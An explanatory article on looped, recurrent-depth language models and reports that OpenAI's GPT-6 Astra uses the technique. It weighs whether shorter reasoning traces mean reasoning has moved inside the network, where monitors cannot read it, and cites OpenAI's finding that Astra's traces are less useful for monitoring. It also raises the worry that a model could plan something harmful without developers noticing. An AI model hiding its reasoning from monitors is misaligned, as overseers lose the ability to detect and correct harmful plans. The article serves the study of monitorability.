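Looping has a modest advantage when models are matched for computation per token, number of parameters and attention storage. *SMELT* (2026), which Raschka also describes, compared looped and ordinary models that were about equal in all three, and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

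### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the technique was recurrent depth, and the information came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development".

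Pachocki was responding to this report when he said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny the use of recurrence. A week later, Raschka still called the design an unconfirmed rumour, though a highly likely one.

The statement puts an upper limit on estimates of Astra's depth, but it doesn't specify whether the model's layers run more than once. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it was 100, Astra could have 50 layers that each run four times or 200 that each run once. Either way, its depth per token would be tiny compared with that of a long trace.

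Looped models can write text other than their final answer. Huginn could write out its steps, and Raschka points out that Astra still produces reasoning traces. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that a looped model's only text is its final answer, which isn't true in general. The concern is that people can't directly read reasoning that happens inside the network, which could make it harder for developers to notice when a model is planning something harmful.

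Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy, and some people took this as a sign of hidden reasoning. Raschka argues that a stronger model would write less anyway, because it makes fewer mistakes to correct. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret for that reason. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation that Astra's traces are somewhat less useful for monitoring than Sol's, mostly because they are shorter and less informative, but this doesn't show that looping is the cause.

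The argument shows that short traces aren't evidence of looping, but it doesn't rule out that some reasoning has moved inside the network. In an earlier note, Raschka accepted that more loops could mean fewer written steps, but added that a larger model would have the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a looped model with an ordinary one that has the same training and similar ability. In a related experiment in August 2026, the *Full-bandwidth transformer* passed each token's final hidden state to the next token in a 1-billion-parameter model. The model's traces on MATH-500 became shorter with no loss of accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.
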